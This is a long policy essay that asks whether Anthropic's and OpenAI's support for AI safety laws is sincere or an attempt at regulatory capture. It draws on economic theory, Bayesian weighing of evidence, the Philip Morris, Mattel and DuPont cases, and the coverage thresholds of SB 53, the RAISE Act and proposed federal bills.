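Many people who would not profit from keeping out Anthropic's rivals want rules at least as strict as the ones Anthropic asks for. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. OpenAI had the best model at the time, so a pause would have given its competitors a chance to catch up.

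*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024 by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, says governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary. Hinton had left Google the year before to speak freely about the risks. In October 2025 he, Bengio and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Anthropic and OpenAI could not carry on as they are under such a ban, so nobody acting on their behalf would ask for it.

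Mowshowitz discusses polling in which large majorities, across party, income and education, wanted AI companies to be liable for harm caused by a chatbot's advice. The public is not trying to protect Anthropic's profits either. Mowshowitz thinks the public goes too far, because a company that had to pay whenever advice turned out badly might have to stop offering chatbots.

The accusers reply that many of the outside experts are not independent of the companies. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, was a main donor to OpenAI in 2017 and has paid for much of the research on AI risk, through an organisation then called Open Philanthropy. Amodei was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, according to the speaker notes for Amodei and Horvitz's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and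 later joined Anthropic. The organisation has also funded Russell's research centre at Berkeley and Bengio's institute in Montreal. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big investment round.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, asked why organisations like Open Philanthropy fund most of the people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Mowshowitz answered that almost nobody else will pay for such forecasts. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 for a project by Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of the more dramatic predictions.

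These financial ties matter most when someone cites the number of experts who agree. A foundation that fears AI tends to fund researchers who already share its fears, so agreement among fifty of its grantees shouldn't be counted as fifty independent opinions. But Hinton, Bengio and Russell were famous before this money existed, and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic has not stopped the institute he helped found from campaigning for a ban that would hurt the company.

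Some people who oppose early regulation also have business ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article in which seventeen authors urged governments to gather more evidence before committing to strict rules. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that the article did not disclose.

Outside support shows that a person can want strict AI rules without expecting to profit from them. These supporters do not back everything the companies propose. Safety advocates, for example, were the main critics of Anthropic's draft bill.

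### Whether safety rules keep rivals out

Another defence is that rules can do little to keep competitors out of frontier AI, because the cost of building a model already keeps them out. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow. In most industries a bigger market has room for more firms, but where customers reward spending on research or advertising, the leaders spend more as the market grows, and a newcomer has to match them.

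Frontier AI fits this description well. Clark estimated that the leading developers had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure in 2025 and would spend hundreds of billions in 2026. A $10 million audit would add 0.1 percent to the costs of a challenger spending $10 billion. Amodei likewise says that AI concentrates power because models improve as developers spend more on them, not because of regulation.

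Other economists think regulation matters more. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), studied American industries over about 40 years. New firms used to enter industries where existing companies had high market values, but they mostly stopped after the late 1990s. The study found that lobbying and regulation explained the change, and economies of scale did not. Regulation held back small firms more than large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily. These results cover the whole economy, though, and few industries have economies of scale like those of frontier AI. Still, Sutton's argument is much stronger for audits than for a power to block models, because a developer can budget for an audit but can't pay to overcome a government's refusal. The argument also barely applies to companies that sell cheap models a year behind the leaders, since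 they spend far less on training.

Safety rules can also stop competitors from cutting precautions to get ahead. Suppose that each of five developers can spend $500 million on precautions. Each one that doesn't adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost every developer $20 billion in lost business. A developer that skips the precautions saves $500 million and adds only $200 million to its own expected losses, so it skips them. If all five reason this way, each expects to lose $1 billion, twice what the precautions would have cost. (The numbers are invented.) In general, where *n* developers each pay *c* for precautions, and skipping them adds a probability *p* of an accident costing each developer *L*, the trap exists whenever

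p × L < c < n × p × L

A law requiring the precautions would make all five developers better off without excluding any of them, even before counting the benefit to the public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar case for compulsory insurance, warning that one careless developer could damage the whole AI industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. A company that asks for rules for this reason is acting in its own interest but isn't trying to shut out its rivals.

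*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine who should have to meet a safety standard when one company builds a general-purpose AI system and others adapt it for particular uses. A weak standard that covers only the adapters can make the final product less safe, probably because the original developer leaves the work to them. A suitable standard for both can improve safety and performance, because each can rely on the other to do its part. These results count against the shift of duties that OpenAI sought in Brussels in 2022 and support Anthropic's present position that the duties should fall on frontier developers.

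Standards can even increase price competition. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) shows this in a model with one high-quality seller and one low-quality seller. A modest minimum forces the worse product to improve, so the two become more alike and compete harder on price. Customers gain, and the high-quality seller loses profit. If Anthropic has the safest models, as it suggests, a modest safety standard could reduce its profit. The result depends on the low-quality seller staying in business, which a demanding standard might prevent. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) also supports minimum standards where customers can't judge quality, but warns that an industry allowed to set its own standards tends to set them too high, because that limits supply and raises prices.

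Defenders often add that heavily regulated industries still thrive. Axios reported that Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs when he asked for mandatory testing in June 2026. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune made the same argument about cars in his August reply to Sacks. He wrote that most people approve of licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated. He conceded that big restaurant chains have more lobbying power than family businesses, but thought the public was still better off with food-safety rules. Sacks had also warned about China, and Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. He also quoted a favourite joke of Stuart Russell's, that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI.

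But an industry can grow while its rules keep out useful products and new companies. Sam Peltzman, the economist who doubted that Stigler's theory fitted safety laws, studied a 1962 law that made American drug companies prove that new medicines worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he estimated that it cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The industry kept growing. Aviation has also grown enormously, yet two companies make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. The cost of developing a jet probably explains more of that than safety certification does.

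The history of generic drugs, which Eric Miller used as a warning in the Washington Examiner, is more encouraging. In 1984 Congress made their approval cheaper by letting manufacturers show that a generic was equivalent to an approved drug without repeating the original clinical trials. Generics went from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine in ten, and they still need the regulator's approval. If a government ran AI safety tests itself for free, it could similarly spare small developers much of the cost.

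### Motive and merit

A rule can be good even if the company that supports it expects to profit. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, endorsed international limits on them. It was developing substitutes that it could sell for more and that smaller producers would have trouble matching. But chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer, which has begun to recover since governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. The agreement would have protected people just as well if DuPont had supported it purely for the money.

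Miller argues against Anthropic's proposals "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". That is legitimate, and people who defend the proposals can do so on the same basis.

Motive matters when legislators have to rely on a company. They can't foresee how every definition in a long bill will work, while the company that drafted it has probably thought about how each one affects its business. Legislators should therefore examine a draft from an interested company more closely than one from a disinterested expert.

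How suspicious to be of AI companies' advocacy at the outset is debatable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for new rules to keep out competitors and have more often exploited existing ones. It also warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals threatened by AI might try to capture an AI regulator. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI regulation especially vulnerable to capture by the industry, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than officials do.

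Motive matters too when a company reports facts that only it can see. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack that AI had carried out mostly without human help. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by the news that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta gives away models that such fears might lead Congress to restrict. Outsiders needed someone independent to examine the evidence, since trusting either company would not settle the matter. A law that forced companies to share such evidence, as Clark's speech proposed for other risks, would be most useful to people who don't believe Anthropic.

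## What evidence would tell capture from sincere advocacy

A company that wants to shut out its rivals and a company that fears a catastrophe may ask for the same audit requirement in the same words. Evidence can distinguish the two motives only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Much of the evidence people cite about AI companies would be about equally likely under either.

### Carpenter and Moss's standard

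Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a standard of proof to go with their definition of capture. They were writing after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when commentators blamed captured agencies for all sorts of failures and seldom offered much evidence. They think that anyone who alleges capture ought to do three things:

1. Offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public needs from regulation that is specific enough for someone else to prove it wrong.
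2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with the intention of causing this, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A critic could meet the first requirement by arguing that the cost to customers of auditing frontier models would exceed the harm the audits prevent. Others could then dispute both estimates, which they couldn't do if the critic said only that whatever helps Anthropic hurts the public.

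The second requirement involves what Engstrom (2013) calls a "difficult counterfactual". A critic of the AI companies has to compare their proposals with what Congress would have passed without their lobbying, which nobody knows.

Accusers most often skip the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss say that an industry can benefit from a rule through coincidence, through a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry, so benefit alone doesn't prove capture. They don't accept motive as proof either.

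Even a striking document may be weak evidence of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act because the new commission "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted this letter for decades as proof that the railroads captured the commission. But Olney was predicting how the commission would act, and Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter is no evidence that it acted that way.

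Very few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think US airline regulation, the example Erickson gives in The Alpena News, comes closest, but even there they find proof of the airlines' own role "elusive". They accept that the test will miss some real capture because they think false accusations are the more common error.

A legislator has to vote and can't wait for that much proof, but a reasonable suspicion is enough for her to ask for a better clause. She may also find it useful to distinguish what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no rule, from strong capture, where it would be better to scrap the rule or start again. They call it corrosive capture when an industry makes regulation weaker than the public interest requires, which is what safety advocates accused Anthropic of attempting with its draft bill.

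### Four explanations

People often argue as if a company must be either cynical or sincere, but at least four explanations are plausible when a company supports a rule that would help it commercially:

- *Deliberate exclusion.* The company wants the rule because it would hurt competitors, and would lose interest in a version that didn't.
- *Sincere belief that happens to pay.* The company thinks the danger is real and would support the rule even if it lost money by it.
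- *Belief bent by interest.* The company's leaders believe what they say, but their commercial position has influenced which dangers worry them and which remedies seem sensible to them.
- *Mild rules to avert harsh ones.* The company expects regulation of some kind and supports a version it can live with, whether or not its rivals suffer.

A company that deliberately used safety rules to shut out rivals would meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. One that was trying to avert harsher rules could meet it too, as a case of corrosive capture. A company whose sincere beliefs were distorted by self-interest probably would not, because Carpenter and Moss require the industry to push regulation away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". But that distortion might harm the public just as much, so legislators have reason to look for it even if scholars wouldn't call it capture.

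Within one company, safety researchers may sincerely believe in the proposed rules while lobbyists are thinking about next year's state laws, and a single bill can contain clauses from both. It often makes more sense to ask whether capture or sincere advocacy explains a particular clause than to ask which explains the whole company.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Deliberate exclusion | Sincere belief that pays | Belief bent by interest | Mild rules to avert harsh ones |
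|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of proposals | High fixed costs and a coverage threshold low enough to reach rivals | Duties follow the danger, including where the company is weak | Duties follow the danger but closely match what the company already does | Light duties, weak enforcement, preemption of stricter laws |
| Amendments that move the burden onto the company | It drops the bill or tries to reverse the change | It stays if the bill still reduces the danger | It finds technical faults in the change, and may yield to argument | It stays if the bill remains milder than the alternative |
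| Conduct when support is costly | Support ends when the cost exceeds the expected gain from weaker rivals | Support mostly continues | Support continues in principle and weakens on expensive details | Support lasts as long as the threat of something harsher |
| Internal documents | Plans that name rivals and estimate their losses | The same fears as in public, with the cost accepted | The same fears as in public, but little thought about remedies that would hurt the company | Comparisons of bills, and advice on when to settle |
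| Investors' reactions when the rule becomes likelier | The company's shares rise and its rivals' fall | No particular pattern | Often the same as for exclusion | Shares rise across the industry if investors had feared worse |

A company's response to amendments is probably the best evidence outsiders can get while a bill is still in Congress. The most revealing amendments keep the bill's safety protections but remove the advantage it gives large developers. Suppose a bill requires audits and a senator proposes that the government pay for small developers' audits. The models would be just as safe, and the large developer would pay no more than before. A company that wanted safety, or just a tolerable law, would have little reason to object, but one that wanted to exclude competitors would no longer get what it wanted from the bill. An amendment that gives the regulator stronger powers is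 a better test of whether a company is trying to avert harsh rules.

Another clue is whether a company supports only rules that impose a fixed cost, or also rules whose cost grows with sales. Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger argued in ProMarket in 2026 that firms of every size will resist a cost per unit, such as a cigarette tax, even where large firms welcome a fixed cost. A company trying to exclude rivals should therefore favor fixed costs such as audits and oppose a charge on every sale. A sincere advocate might accept either if it made the product safer.

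Internal documents can be the most conclusive evidence, but they usually come out through lawsuits, years after the vote. They are also poor evidence of whether a belief is sincere or shaped by self-interest, since an executive who has talked himself into a convenient opinion will write the same memos as one who reached it honestly. A better test is whether he would still support the rule if it became expensive for his company.

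An analyst would compare each company's share price movements with the whole market's on days when the rule became more or less likely. The differences are evidence of what investors expect the rule to do, and so of its effect, but they are little help in determining why a company supports it. Even if the company gained and its rivals lost whenever the rule became more likely, the rule might still serve the public, as the ozone treaty that DuPont supported did.

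### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds of capture afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if capture ÷ probability of the evidence if sincerity)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence is nearly useless, however vivid it is.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that either deliberate exclusion ("capture") or sincere belief ("sincerity") explains a company's advocacy. An observer who starts with even odds sees the company endorse a rule that binds both itself and its competitors. A company bent on exclusion would also endorse such a rule, public-spirited as it sounds, if it hurt competitors more. Suppose the probability of endorsement is 0.8 under capture and 0.7 under sincerity, since some sincere companies would prefer a different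 rule. The odds of capture become 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, and its probability rises from 50 to 53 percent, so the endorsement barely helps the observer distinguish capture from sincerity.

Next, a committee rewrites the bill so that most of the cost falls on the company, and the company still supports it. If that continued support has a probability of 0.2 under capture and 0.6 under sincerity, the odds of capture become 1.14 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.38, and the probability of capture falls to about 28 percent. If the company had stopped supporting the bill instead, the ratio would have been 0.8 ÷ 0.4, and the probability of capture would have risen to about 70 percent.

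Continued support in this example is a costly signal, an action that a sincere advocate would take and an insincere one would avoid because it is expensive. The probability of continued support under capture is 0.2 rather than zero because an insincere company might expect the bill to fail, or hope, like Olney, to make the regulator useful later. A company gives up very little by supporting a bill that is sure to fail, so the test works best when the bill has a real chance of passing.

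People who start from different opinions can accept the same evidence and still disagree. Someone who began 80 percent sure of capture would be about 60 percent sure after both steps.

It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. An observer who treated ten endorsements of the same rule as separate pieces of evidence, each with the ratio 0.8 ÷ 0.7, would end up 79 percent sure of capture. But a company that has endorsed a rule once will naturally do so again, so the next nine endorsements add almost nothing.

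In practice, if the probability of exclusion were 28 percent, the remaining 72 percent would be divided between sincerity and other explanations. For example, a company might keep supporting the amended bill because a harsher one was coming, and the probability of this explanation would rise by at least as much as the probability of sincerity.

"They would profit" is a weak argument for any one of the four explanations, because the company would gain from the rule under all of them. Stigler defended inferring purpose from profit. He wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", as quoted by Carpenter and Moss. Coulter relies on the same inference when she mocks the idea that Philip Morris's tobacco lobbying had nothing to do with its market share. Carpenter and Moss answer Stigler with a warning from the economist Roger Noll that all regulation redistributes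 income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

A company that would clearly lose from a rule is probably not supporting it to exclude anyone. Profit also helps predict behaviour across many companies. Macedoni and Weinberger trained an algorithm to classify more than 20,000 lobbying reports as supporting or opposing regulation. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than firms at the 25th. The pattern remained when they allowed for lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of social responsibility. This is a good reason to start with some suspicion of large companies that ask for rules. But 12 points is a modest difference, and we can't tell from a lobbying report what the firm believed.

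Sounding worried is also weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that wanted to frighten legislators into excluding its competitors would sound worried too. Statements made in private, or before the speaker had anything to sell, are better evidence.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris is the best documented of the past cases because of lawsuits. For *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone searched internal documents that became public after the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with 46 states. They found about 3,000 related to the company's wish for regulation.

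In the 1990s Philip Morris and other companies sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, and in March 2000 they won in the Supreme Court. But *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) notes that Philip Morris had said in February that it was open to some regulation. So the company changed its position before it knew it would win.

Philip Morris wanted regulation that would not let the FDA remove all the nicotine from cigarettes or make them taste unpleasant. It wanted warnings to be in words only and cover a quarter of the pack. It also insisted on keeping the part of a 1965 law that preempted state rules on warnings and that courts had read as blocking some claims for damages. Its public policy paper did not mention this demand. Its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told colleagues he had warned Senate staff that the company "would do everything in our power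 to kill" any bill that repealed that part of the law.

The papers help explain why Philip Morris supported FDA regulation. The company's poor image was hurting its share price, influence and employee morale. In a poll it commissioned in March 2001, the share of people with an unfavourable opinion of the company fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that month that regulation was part of a plan for Philip Morris to be seen as a normal company. Executives also thought regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of the time than from a later Democratic one.

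McDaniel and Malone summarise the company's aims as legitimacy, a reputation for responsibility and a better position in lawsuits. They do not list excluding competitors, which is surprising given how the case is remembered. CBS News reported that Lorillard, a smaller competitor, called the bill "the Marlboro Monopoly Act".

Philip Morris also tested several public explanations on 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. The company then emphasised stability and predictability. So even a company that admits a commercial motive may be doing so because the admission tested well. Philip Morris could also fake reluctance, as when Parrish told the Washington Post in June 2001 that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill, while its public relations firm was apparently writing talking points for the bill's sponsor.

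The competitors had reason to complain about the limits on advertising. Reynolds had less than 30 percent of the US market in 2009 and Lorillard about 10 percent, against about 51 percent for Philip Morris, according to CStore Decisions' *Big Tobacco May Benefit from FDA Ruling* (2009). But the law also exempted cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 from the approval that new products needed, which protected every established company, including Reynolds and Lorillard. Barker thought an earlier version of the bill was an example of capture but admitted that it contained "no smoking gun". He wrote that less advertising would probably shrink the whole cigarette market, and he called the split within the industry a mystery.

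The amendment test can be applied to Philip Morris's support for tobacco bills. In *FDA legislation*, Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says that health groups opposed the 2001 bills, which Philip Morris liked, because of their loopholes. By 2004 there was a stronger bill, which lawmakers had negotiated for months to satisfy both the health groups and Philip Morris, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Philip Morris supported that bill too. By 2007, when Myers defended the bill, 63 national health organisations supported it. The 2009 law required large picture warnings and banned words such as "light", both of which Philip Morris had resisted.

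The documents fit an attempt to avert harsher rules much better than they fit sincerity, though an observer who considered only exclusion and sincerity would have taken the company's conduct as evidence of sincerity. The company gave way on warnings and lost part of the preemption it wanted, but the law still protected its main business, since the FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. The company also gained the respectability that it had paid pollsters to measure. A concession suggests sincerity only if the company isn't getting something more valuable in return.

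The public benefit is disputed. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) welcomed the picture warnings and the return of some power over advertising to the states. It also warned that the FDA would have to consider so many things before issuing a rule, including the risk of a black market, that the industry could sue for years. Cigarette companies did sue over the first picture warnings, and an appeals court struck the warnings down in 2012. Philip Morris had stayed out of that lawsuit. The FDA finished a new set of warnings in 2020, but lawsuits were still delaying them in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

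The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to under 12 percent in 2022, but it had been falling for decades, and higher taxes and electronic cigarettes also contributed. Philip Morris still sold a little under half of the country's cigarettes in the early 2020s, so the law did not create the monopoly that Lorillard predicted.

### Mattel and toy testing

In 2007, Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than 2 million toys in six recalls related to lead. Dozens of other companies had recalls too, and in 2008 Congress set strict limits on lead in children's products. It also required both large and small manufacturers to have products for children 12 and under tested by an independent laboratory.

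Congress passed this law because parents were frightened. Reason's *Plastic Politics* reports that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for a clause that would let it use "firewalled" laboratories, which belong to the manufacturer but have safeguards against pressure from its managers. Congress included the clause. The Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* reported that the Consumer Product Safety Commission quietly granted Mattel's request to use its own laboratories in August 2009. Seven Mattel laboratories were the first to qualify, according to Claims Journal (2009).

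Small manufacturers had the heaviest burden. Testing one model of toy could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. A $1,000 test adds $5 per toy in a batch of 200, but half a cent per toy in a batch of 200,000. Jill Chuckas, owner of the small business Crafty Baby, complained in the Honolulu Advertiser that Mattel's laboratories "were the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with". Don Mays of Consumers Union told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the exemption was a little like "the fox guarding the henhouse".

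There is little evidence that Mattel used the law against people like Chuckas. A company that only wanted to save money and trouble would have lobbied for the same clause. The exemption was also open to other companies. A later notice from the commission (CPSC) lists firewalled laboratories belonging to MeadWestvaco and a Chinese printing company, along with two more of Mattel's. But in practice only a company with its own accredited laboratory could use the exemption, which ruled out Crafty Baby.

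Whether Mattel opposed relief for small toymakers would be better evidence. The commission delayed the testing rules for a year, and in 2011 Congress amended the law and let the smallest manufacturers use cheaper methods for some requirements. This relief cost Mattel nothing, so if the company had lobbied against it, by far the most likely explanation would be that it wanted to shut out rivals. Reason's account establishes only that Mattel lobbied for its own exemption. No lawsuit has made Mattel's files on this public, as the tobacco cases did with Philip Morris's. On the public record, Mattel looks most like a company that was about to be regulated anyway and wanted the cheapest way to comply.

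Children probably gained from the law. By the commission's count, toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013, and none of the 31 was for lead. The limits on lead may have contributed more to this drop than the testing requirement did, and manufacturers had begun checking their Chinese suppliers more carefully after 2007 regardless of the law. If there was capture here, it was weak by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the public was better off with the law than without it but would have been better off still if Congress had considered small toymakers in 2008.

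### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont eventually supported limits on chlorofluorocarbons, but its earlier behaviour doesn't fit a long plan to replace a cheap product with an expensive one. After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy ozone, DuPont disputed the science and promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Around 1980 it helped found an industry alliance against further rules, and soon afterwards, when American regulation seemed unlikely, it cut back its research on substitutes. A company planning to profit from a ban would have kept that research going.

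By the time DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and a lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the US government toward new rules. American producers therefore faced restrictions that their European competitors might escape. An international agreement would bind everyone, so it made sense for DuPont to support one rather than risk US-only rules, whatever its executives thought of the science.

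The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to cut CFC consumption by half over about a decade. The United States carried out the cuts by giving existing producers allowances in proportion to their 1986 output. This kept out new producers and raised the price of the remaining supply, as Stigler would have predicted. But Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to recover the extra profit.

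The most informative evidence is from March 1988. Three senators had asked DuPont to keep its old promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals altogether, which went well beyond what the treaty required. The chemicals brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2 percent of the company's revenue.

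New evidence about the ozone layer explains why DuPont refused to stop making CFCs on 4 March and agreed to on 24 March, and a plan to exclude competitors does not. However, stopping had also become much cheaper than it would have been in 1975, because the treaty had already limited the old market and created one for substitutes. DuPont's managers may well have been sincere both times and found the science easier to accept when they had less to lose, in which case the company's interests influenced what they sincerely believed.

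Historians still disagree about how much DuPont expected to gain. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company had used regulation as a commercial strategy. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), disputed the popular story that DuPont already had substitutes ready when it changed sides. Historians have far fewer internal documents than they do for tobacco, so they have had to rely more on the order of events.

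Customers paid for the change, since the substitutes cost several times as much and manufacturers had to redesign refrigerators and air conditioners. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down. But the public benefited greatly. According to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. However much DuPont hoped to earn, this was not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because policy moved toward the public interest.

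## Who would bear the cost of the rules the companies support

To shut out rivals through regulation, a company needs rules that apply to them. One way to test the accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore to work out which developers would have to comply with the laws the two companies have endorsed and the proposals they have published, and how much compliance would cost those developers.

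### The two state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Such a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company like Google from escaping the law by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

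An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. If it rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A ten-person startup would not spend nearly that much, but one that had raised a few hundred million dollars could.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

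The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from a large developer. A smaller frontier developer that never published its report would break the law without facing this penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, adopting its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and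 $3 million for any later one.

New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and they must pay a share of the department's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The final law exempts academic research and doesn't require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

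### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's figure. A developer would also need either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. A developer that met neither financial condition would have no duties, not even the short report California requires. Since 10²⁵ operations cost only about $14 million at the rental price above, small companies would be exempt mainly because of the financial conditions.

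Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, maintain a security programme and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Fines would grow with a developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also wants some way to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers legislators several options.

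OpenAI's latest federal proposal is a 9 September essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026). He asks for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Developers would have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent. Stanciuc lists evaluation gates before deployment among the requested rules, but in the essay the gate is a step OpenAI added for its own Astra model.

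Lehane wants the rules to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems" and to exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He gives no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending, so it is unclear which companies would be exempt. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Khan (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's earlier proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), specified preemption much more fully than it defined thresholds.

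The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, with the upper two based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits.

| Law or proposal | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
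|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
| RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, plus a filing and a fee for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Testing, outside evaluation, security, public reports | Rises with worldwide revenue | Proposal |
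| OpenAI's September essay | A "handful" of laboratories; no figures | Testing, outside assessment, monitoring, incident reports | None given | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, basic tier | Over 10²⁶ operations | Model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation per day | In the House |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, over 36 months | Also a safety plan and yearly audit | Same | In the House |
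| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, over 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Same | In the House |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are far above the $500 million threshold. The typical AI startup builds a product on somebody else's model, so it has not trained a frontier model, and it is also far below the threshold. These rules would barely affect most of the companies that Andreessen and Sacks say they want to protect. The developers worth examining are the few that train their own large models but are still much smaller than the leaders.

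### What compliance would cost

Stanciuc argues that OpenAI's proposals would set a minimum that a small company "has to build a department to reach", while the leading developers already meet it. She does not estimate what the department would cost. Suppose complying costs every developer the same $10 million a year.

Published cost estimates for comparable duties are lower. Congress tightened the auditing of listed companies' financial controls after the Enron scandal, and a 2009 survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission put the average company's cost at about $2.3 million a year.

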